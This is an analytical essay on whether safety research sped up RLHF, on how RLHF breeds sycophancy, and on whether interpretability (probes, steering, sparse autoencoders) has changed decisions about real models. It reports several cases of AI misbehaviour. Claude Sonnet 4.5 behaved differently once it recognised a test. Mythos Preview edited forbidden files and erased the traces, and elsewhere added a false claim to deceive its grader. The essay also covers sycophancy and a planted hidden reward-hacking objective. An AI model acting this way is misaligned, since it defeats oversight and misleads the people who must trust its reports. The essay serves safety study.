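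Schulman worked on both reinforcement learning and AI safety, so Schulman's record is only weak evidence that companies would have trained models on human feedback without safety researchers. Schulman wrote PPO and its forerunner, which Christiano's 2017 robot experiments used, and clearly needed no safety argument to work on reinforcement learning. But Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 with Amodei and Christiano, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and later went to Anthropic to work on aligning language models, according to Stanford's HAI institute. Before InstructGPT, Schulman worked on WebGPT, which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using the web. Of the 18 WebGPT authors listed by the podcast TalkRL, five, including Schulman, also worked on InstructGPT. We can't know what the WebGPT team would have done without alignment researchers as colleagues.

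### Would something simpler have done the job?

GPT-3 was awkward to use because people had to write elaborate prompts full of examples to get what they wanted. Any company selling such a model had a reason to fix that, but RLHF was not the only way to do it.

The tests of InstructGPT give a rough idea of how well the substitutes for RLHF worked. Ouyang and colleagues compared models against a baseline version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' written answers. People preferred the full RLHF model to this baseline about 73% of the time. They preferred GPT-3 trained on FLAN or T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, to the baseline only 30% and 27% of the time. So imitating good answers achieved a fair part of what RLHF did, and the academic datasets did much worse, partly because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and the datasets were full of classification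 and short questions.

OpenAI's sales in 2022 point the same way. Its model text-davinci-002 learned by imitating those outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, with no reward model. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF and came out only days before ChatGPT. The company with the most RLHF experience in the world therefore sold a simpler kind of model for much of that year. Christiano thought the difference in quality between the two was modest, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on well-written dialogues. Habryka doubted this. Good dialogues are hard to write in bulk, and RLHF gives finer control over what a chatbot won't say, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. (Habryka's later example was Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot "Sydney", apparently built without RLHF.)

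Even without safety researchers, companies would almost certainly have trained models on human feedback by 2022 or soon after, because one way to do it is simply to rate a model's outputs and train it on the best ones. Safety researchers probably brought forward a much harder method, which is to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it.

### How much time did safety researchers save?

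Without safety researchers, the full method of training on human feedback would plausibly have reached commercial language models six months to two years later. This estimate assumes that OpenAI would still have existed and trained GPT-3.

The low estimate applies if Google or someone else already had a scoring model like LaMDA's in early 2022 and soon tried reinforcement learning with it. The middle estimate is for a team with no safety background that started when GPT-3 went on sale in mid-2020 and had only the academic papers to work from. OpenAI took about 18 months to get from its 2020 paper on summarising to InstructGPT. A less experienced team might have needed twice as long, which would have delayed the method from early 2022 to mid-2023.

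The high end applies if companies would have waited for a hit chatbot, trained on written dialogues, to show them there was a market. They moved fast after ChatGPT. *‘preference learning’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, includes a series of papers from 2023, among them the one for Meta's Llama 2, whose chat version used RLHF. Llama 2 came out that July, eight months after ChatGPT, but Meta had OpenAI's published method to follow. Without a published method, RLHF might not have arrived until 2024.

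A delay of much more than two years seems unlikely, because by late 2024 companies were running reinforcement learning on language models for mathematics and code, and human preferences would have been a small addition. That argument is weaker if the later work grew out of skills and software that RLHF teams had built. TeamDay's *John Schulman* also quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field left something very valuable undone for three or four years, and might have done so again. If the chance of a four-year delay is 10% and the chance of a one-year delay is 90%, the average delay is 1.3 years.

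The absence of any one researcher would have caused a much shorter delay. If Christiano hadn't worked on this, Irving or Amodei would probably have pursued something similar at OpenAI, and Leike at DeepMind, so the delay might have been a few months.

Internal records from Google and Meta between 2020 and 2022 would do the most to narrow the estimate of how long RLHF would have been delayed without safety researchers. A dated proposal to train a chatbot against human ratings, from engineers with no ties to the safety teams, would cut the estimate to a few months. A record of managers rejecting such a proposal as too expensive would raise it. If OpenAI's data showed that customers barely noticed the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, it would mean that the early arrival of full RLHF mattered little to business, regardless of who deserves the credit for it.

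## Did training on human feedback help or harm safety?

RLHF made chatbots more truthful, better at following instructions and less willing to help with crimes. It also made them easier to sell, and so probably brought powerful AI forward by a few days to a couple of months. Nobody has shown that it lowered the risk of severe harm, but there is a reasonable case that it did so a little, mainly by giving researchers a working system to study and improve.

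### What Christiano hoped to gain

By early 2023, some people in the safety community thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends the decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020.

The defence of RLHF starts from Christiano's view that the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system towards the actions they rated highly. He expected trouble with this because consequences are hard to judge, and because a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. Possible remedies included debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a hard question. But all the remedies needed a model that could learn from expensive human judgements, so RLHF had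 to come first.

A working version would also show researchers how the method actually failed, when before they had only arguments about how it might. The engineering experience would help with more complicated schemes later. Yudkowsky often dismisses such schemes as too complicated to work in practice, but Christiano thinks some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

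Christiano also says that better RLHF does not automatically mean better alignment. He wants researchers to argue that each project addresses an important failure, such as a model that apparently has information it doesn't report, or a task where people can't easily check the answer. Much commercial work on making chatbots more pleasant would not meet that standard.

Christiano admits a weak point in this case. Most of the follow-up research worked badly on GPT-3 and only started working on later models. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting in models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked on something that was effective at small scale. This removes a good part of the benefit of doing RLHF early, because the main reason for doing so was to lay the groundwork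 for later research.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The critics' main complaint is that training on human feedback accelerated AI development. In the comments under the essay, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest being spent inside firms like Google and Microsoft. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that total, a share Christiano was happy to accept.

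If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% more money would produce about one extra week of progress (0.02 × 52), and a year with 5% more would produce 2.6 weeks. Christiano guessed that a general rise in investment of this size would add one to two weeks, or less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. The guess depends on factors such as diminishing returns and how much skilled people matter compared with money. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, Christiano estimated one to four weeks.

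Habryka estimated that the same $10 billion would bring general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, 8 to 16 weeks sooner. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building it, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying the one to two weeks expected from ordinary investment by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of his estimate comes from his view that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

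| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment in 2023 | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Extra weight for money aimed at general AI | None stated | 3–5 times |
| Acceleration from the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |
| Acceleration due to RLHF research | A few days | At least 4–8 weeks |

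The last row is the relevant one for RLHF, and its estimates are the roughest. Habryka's is just half the figure in the row for the whole release. Christiano describes his as a wild guess, and it covers his work at OpenAI, which included early language models as well as RLHF.

Much of the remaining gap is explained by the chance that the boom would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought that people in 2022 badly underestimated language models and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the boom would have started then anyway, ChatGPT moved the extra spending forward by three and a half months, and the result of the proportional calculation falls from between one and 2.6 weeks to between two and five days. But GPT-4 might have had a quieter reception without ChatGPT before it. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated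 that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users after two months, faster growth than they could recall for any consumer internet app. When Habryka saw that figure, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

The total of $200 to $500 billion is also shaky. One commenter worked out that if four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when their whole staffs were around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion becomes nearly 7% of it. (In a market that small, though, ChatGPT might not have attracted $10 billion.)

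Habryka also worried about the number of competitors, which an estimate of acceleration in weeks doesn't capture. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and that AI would be much harder to regulate with both of them racing. Another commenter replied that dominant companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs increase public support for regulation. Governments did react quickly, with Britain's AI taskforce and President Biden's executive order both coming within a year of ChatGPT. If an early alarm gave governments more time to prepare, some of the acceleration was worthwhile. Christiano thought it plausible that hastening the alarm was good overall.

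### Can everything have caused the boom?

Christiano objected more generally to crediting ChatGPT with the $10 billion. Anyone who does so should presumably give similar credit to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, better chips, and the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). He complained that effects this large would add up to far more than the amount by which AI investment could have varied.

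Habryka tried to show that his $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was plausible. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% depending on the year, which is $100 to $250 billion, and that products account for half of that variation, or $50 to $125 billion. The $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of the share due to products, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then corrected the objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the total variance, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that moves it by $10 billion either way contributes 10², or 100. There could be a hundred causes of that size, and ChatGPT would account for 1% of the variance. By the same rule, there could be only four causes of $50 billion each, so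 the rule can exclude greatly inflated estimates, but not one of $10 billion.

Shares of credit can also add up to more than 100% when causes depend on each other, as with the advances that went into a missile. The AI boom may have needed both a striking chatbot and rivals ready to respond to it.

### Was Bing's "Sydney" a fair test?

RLHF deserves much of the credit for ChatGPT's impact only if supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, would have made a clearly worse product. Microsoft seemed to provide a test of this in February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users soon provoked the chatbot, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, into arguments and threats. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) confirms that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft found that very long chats could produce answers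 that were repetitive, unhelpful or in the wrong tone, and limited the length of each chat.

Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". If he was right about the training, Sydney provided a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison between similar models trained with and without RLHF.

But the cases weren't very similar. Sydney ran on a different model and could search the web, where it took in whatever it found, including text that users had planted. Christiano also thought Microsoft had trained it poorly even by the standards of supervised training. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF.

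The bigger problem is that outsiders were partly guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Gwern Branwen inferred that there had been no RLHF from Sydney's behavior and from a Microsoft presentation that described only supervised methods. This fits the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. However, The New Yorker later described RLHF on Microsoft's version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Branwen suspected that this happened after the launch. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have tried its existing RLHF model on the new system without success. If so, Sydney is an example of RLHF failing rather than of a model trained without it.

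So we can conclude very little from Sydney. Still, one commenter made a useful guess about it, that the two methods may produce similar answers most of the time but differ much more in how often they produce terrible ones. Terrible answers matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Christiano based his view that the difference was modest on head-to-head comparisons, which mostly measure ordinary answers.

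Newer studies mostly favour adding reinforcement learning to supervised training. *RLSR* (2025) reports that all three models it tried did better on two tests of open-ended writing when trained with both methods than with supervised training alone, though the rewards came from supervised data and not from people's comparisons. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning now plays the main role in aligning frontier models. A plausible reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that qualities like tone and harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate. However, *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) argues that supervised training on carefully chosen examples controls harmful behaviour more directly. It also credits such examples with making the output of DeepSeek's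 R1 model readable, which reinforcement learning alone had failed to do.

This suggests RLHF mattered more to ChatGPT than Christiano said. But we can't infer much from today's models about how well a chatbot trained with supervised learning instead would have sold in 2022, so Habryka's "at least half" is still a guess.

### What RLHF improved

Before RLHF, a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests instead of an explanation (Fortune, 2022).

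InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3 and did better on several measures of safety. Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks that required it to use only a supplied text, it added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. It also often answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true.

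Refusals came to matter more as models became more capable. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that GPT-4, after pretraining alone, gave step-by-step instructions for making explosives at home. OpenAI then used ratings from hundreds of human testers to train it to give safer answers, which removed some of this behaviour. Such refusals are the most direct way RLHF could reduce severe harm, but they only help if users can't get round them or use a less careful company's model.

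Later alignment methods, including training on AI feedback, also build on RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers using RLHF commercially keep updating the comparisons, safety policies and reward models. It adds that AI judges may pass on their own biases.

If companies would have adopted RLHF about a year later anyway, safety researchers are responsible for only about a year of its benefits and harms.

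### Why the training produces flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, is the best-documented form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without giving people what they wanted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the simplest case, RLHF makes sycophancy worse whenever answers that agree with a mistaken user get higher scores than answers that correct them.

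For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before RLHF, and raters prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time. That preference gives agreeing answers a reward one point higher. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), and the model agrees 40% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 65%. Flattery grows most where the model is unsure, since a model that knew the subject well and agreed only 2% of the time would rise to 5% with the full penalty.

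Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher, but reduced it on the others.

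OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

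OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained why an update had made its model sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

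*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes too far in arguing that asking people which answer is better will always reward answers that merely sound agreeable, and that more data therefore cannot fix flattery. In Shapira's tests, the reward models favoured the correction on most questions, and OpenAI's earlier mix of rewards had kept flattery within bounds. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty for agreement that would in theory stop RLHF from increasing flattery, but it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. The pressure towards flattery seems constant, so developers have to keep correcting for it, and GPT-4o shows how easily they can get this wrong.

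### Does RLHF hide what it cannot fix?

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but safety researchers worry more about faults that nobody notices. If developers choose models by how good their actions look to an overseer, a badly aligned model may learn to look well aligned. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* accepts this concern but finds no compelling alternative, since nearly all machine learning trains a model towards some score.

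Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or deliberately use weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results. RLHF would then make it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He also expected that companies without RLHF would cover up the same symptoms with cruder fixes.

That answer is good for research but less good for what companies do with the results. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because its measurements looked fine, but ordinary users could recognise the fault. When a model is better than its raters at the task they are rating, a fault may get past both the tests and the users. Christiano hopes that AI assistants will help people judge such work. He accepts that if they can't, and training on human judgement turns out to be a dead end for the most capable systems, most of the claimed benefits of RLHF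 were never real.

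## Has interpretability changed a decision about a real model?

Interpretability has changed how Anthropic trains its models and how at least two companies watch for misuse. No public record shows that it changed whether or how a company released a model. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on testing each new model, so it is largely the company's account of its own work.

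### How researchers look inside a model

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can record these numbers and change them while the model is running. Nobody decided in advance what the numbers would stand for.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect a model's activations on texts that have some property, such as asking for malware, and on texts that don't. They then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present. In an invented example with three activations, the weights are 2, −1 and 0. A text with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.6, and a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag it. Real probes use thousands of activations but need very little extra computation, because the model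 has already produced the activations.

Steering means changing a model's activations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an example. Researchers ran the model on a sentence describing it as an AI undergoing testing, and on another describing it as an AI talking to a user. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction that roughly means "this is a test". They could then subtract some multiple of that direction at every word to push the model away from the idea. The multiple has to be large enough to have an effect, but not so large that the model writes nonsense.

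Single neurons are often hard to interpret because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts that rarely occur together if the concepts produce activations of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron then stands for any one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the concepts. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list, and its training minimises

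loss = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

where λ sets how strongly it prefers to use few features. In the example, it should find the three directions. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

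Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic's researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that describes activations in English. One copy of a model is trained to put an activation into words, and another copy is trained to rebuild the activation from those words. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description kept much of the information. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur in the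 descriptions for many words of a text.

### Four levels of influence

A finding from inside a model can affect a company to different degrees:

1. The company reports it.
2. It changes what the evaluators believe about the model.
3. It changes training or a safeguard.
4. It changes whether or how the company releases the model.

The table places the main public cases on this scale.

| Date | Case | Greatest documented effect |
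|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI finds a feature behind widespread misbehaviour in models it had spoiled on purpose | Changed beliefs |
| September 2025 | Anthropic suppresses Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests | Changed beliefs |
| November 2025 | Anthropic drops training data that may teach models to spot tests | Changed training, together with behavioural evidence |
| Early 2026 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe misuse probes in their products | Changed a safeguard |
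| February 2026 | Anthropic reads unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed beliefs |
| February 2026 | Anthropic audits Claude Mythos Preview before wide use by staff | Informed a decision about internal use but did not visibly change it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reports on monitoring features while it trained Mythos Preview | Changed training |
| Later in 2026 | Anthropic describes test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 and rule-breaking in Claude Mythos 5 | Reported |

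### A perfect score on a test the model recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 scenarios of an Anthropic safety test that gave it a reason to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The result was suspicious because in more than 80% of the scenarios the model also wrote that the situation looked like a test. It might have behaved worse if the scenarios had looked real.

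To find out, Anthropic first compared the finished model with a version from earlier in post-training. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text had become more active on such scenarios. The researchers then took 14 directions that might represent the idea of a test and suppressed them one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts like the one about testing.

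Suppressing any of these features made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and in 8% to 9% at most. When the researchers suppressed ten random features just as strongly, the model never misbehaved, so disturbing the network was not enough on its own to cause the misbehaviour.

This changed what a careful evaluator should believe about the model, because its perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. The size of the effect is less certain. The steered new model's eight or nine failures in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, so we can't tell from this test whether it was better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. Anthropic also pointed out that the model need not have been scheming, since noticing a test might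 simply have reminded it of its ethical principles.

OpenAI's main contribution is its work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that they could use to predict and control the bad behaviour, and training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. The findings are useful to anyone training models, but OpenAI had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, and the study did not concern a product decision.

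Anthropic's 2026 findings mostly help evaluators interpret faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their English descriptions helped to diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and revealed cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised its reckless actions as violations while taking them. This kind of finding could matter a lot, because a model that breaks a rule knowingly probably needs different training from one that breaks it by mistake.

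### Changes to training and safeguards

While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed kinds of training data that it suspected of making models better at spotting tests. It cites evidence of this problem from both Sonnet 4.5's writing and its activations. The change worked only partly. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 had, although suppressing its awareness of being tested changed its behaviour less than it had changed Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing random features also changed its behaviour somewhat this time, so some of that smaller effect probably came from interfering with the model's activations, whichever features were suppressed.

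The clearest case of interpretability changing training is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. Anthropic chose features for behaviours such as deception, unsafe actions and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's activation was in roughly the top 1% of its usual range. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model being trained was only reading about deception. Staff then read the most worrying ones.

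In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but rewarding it might have taught the model to override restrictions it represents as moral. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way, though it describes the fixes only in general terms. It never used the features themselves as a training signal. That was probably wise, because a model trained against a detector might learn to misbehave without triggering it.

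These features are also hard to use as controls. In a session where Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have had, researchers turned up a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model searched less, because it more often recognised the danger and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, because the model then didn't consider that approach at all. In other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common. An engineer therefore can't tell from a label like "unsafe code" what will happen when the feature changes.

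Of all interpretability methods, probes have seen the most use in products. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work had informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, and that combining a probe with a language model that reads the conversation gave the best accuracy for the cost. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it introduced six probes to detect cybersecurity misuse.

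It is debatable whether a misuse probe counts as interpretability. It uses a model's internals, but only to detect dangerous requests, and it doesn't explain anything. Sceptics could fairly call it a classifier that takes little compute. Still, it makes a difference to users, unlike most of the more ambitious research.

### The nearest thing to a changed release

No public case reaches the fourth level, where a finding about a model's internals changes a release. The closest is a check Anthropic introduced in February 2026, before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent on internal systems. Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test. In one, they suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested and repeated an automated audit of its behaviour. The team found no evidence of coherent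 misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders agreed.

Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and designed the method to erase itself afterwards. Anthropic admits that the 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. The automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and the check was too short to catch rare faults.

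So interpretability was part of a real decision, and a bad enough result could presumably have delayed internal use. But the result was reassuring, and reassuring results influence decisions too. If Anthropic had relied on the check and stopped monitoring, it might have been worse off than with no check at all. Anthropic later limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability rather than the interpretability result.

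Probes arguably already affect how companies release models, but it seems unlikely that any release so far would have been impossible without them. Blocking dangerous requests allows Anthropic to offer a risky model to everyone, and probes made this blocking cheaper. Anthropic had already done it without probes in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that read only the text.

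### Four teams and a planted objective

The strongest evidence that interpretability could inform a release decision comes from an experiment. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim, to exploit flaws in the reward models used in RLHF, and challenged four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on documents about invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents.

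Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tricks to make the model reveal the aim, and searches of the training data. Amodei says that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools, but he doesn't say that they needed those tools.

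The experiment cannot show that interpretability helped the successful teams, because they also had the training data, which the other team lacked. That data contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, so a good text search might have been enough. There were also only four teams. If one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

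Real models are harder to audit. The organisers had planted a fault for the teams to find, but in an ordinary audit there may be no fault. An aim that emerges by accident might not be described in any documents, and might not be a single, clear aim. It is also hard to interpret an audit that finds nothing when researchers understand only a small fraction of the network.

A later test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addresses one of these weaknesses. AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the English descriptions did better than those with other tools. Some succeeded without the training data, which is better evidence that activations contain useful clues, although the researchers had still planted the fault.

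### When simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of that year it measured success mainly by how well the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he doubted that the team learned much in those months. The work improved when the team asked what the technique could be used for.

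In March 2025, the team published results in which ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Nanda argues more broadly that sparse autoencoders do worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but do well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and want ideas they would not have thought of.

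Nanda's favourite example of useful work is the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment. Most of the directions Anthropic suppressed in it were features from a sparse autoencoder, and the autoencoder also showed that features for fake content had grown stronger during training. So Nanda goes a bit too far in the talk by crediting the experiment's success to subtracting the activations for a single pair of prompts and saying that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing. The experiment still fits Nanda's own distinction, since Anthropic used the autoencoder to work out where to look and then tested the idea with quite crude steering.

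*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six other members of the team, sets out the new policy. The team now tries to solve problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on concrete tasks. Nanda's researchers may explore freely, but after about two weeks they should look for an objective test of whether they have found anything true and useful.

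Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. In April 2025, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has since shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are more optimistic than Nanda's. Investigators increasingly want to know what a model was "thinking" when it caused a real incident, and these incidents have included cyberattacks on real people and systems.

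Some new research questions whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons in openly available models. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as using methods that need training, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If that holds for the largest models, researchers may have spent a lot of effort avoiding a problem that was smaller than they thought.

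### Would behavioural tests have led to the same decisions?

For most of the decisions on record, behavioural evidence would probably have been enough. Anyone who read Sonnet 4.5's answers would have distrusted its perfect score, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a test. A few weeks later, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also often wrote that it recognised the scenarios, and Anthropic declined to report full results from them because it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. The steering experiment added a valuable estimate of how much Sonnet 4.5's awareness mattered, but even without that estimate, Anthropic would very likely have tried to reduce test awareness in the next model.

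Another case from Opus 4.5 allows a more direct comparison between interpretability and another method. Researchers inserted false and damaging stories about Anthropic into the model's search results, and the model answered the user without mentioning them. Its activations suggested that it represented this as concealment. The researchers then had the model write an analysis of the conversation as though it came from an outside document. In 12 of 30 attempts, the analysis raised the concern that the answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. Anthropic says this method largely supported the interpretability findings. The method only requires the ability to make a model continue a piece of text.

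Automated monitoring of Mythos Preview's transcripts found clear cases of the model covering its tracks, and researchers examined its activations to interpret what it had done. They also wanted to know why post-training had made the model more prone to cheat on tasks. They could not trace this to particular features, but in some cases they found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases.

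Monitoring features during training is harder to replace. Many of the actions it flagged, such as searching a computer for a task's grading criteria, were plain to see in the transcripts, but nobody can read several hundred thousand transcripts by hand. Anthropic had already used Claude models to summarise that many from Opus 4.5's training, but an automated summary may miss something that looks innocent. Features gave Anthropic another way to choose which transcripts to read.

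Sometimes important information is missing from the transcript. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. English descriptions of its activations referred to fooling a grader, but its written reasoning did not. A suspicious reader could have guessed the motive from the false line, but with less evidence.

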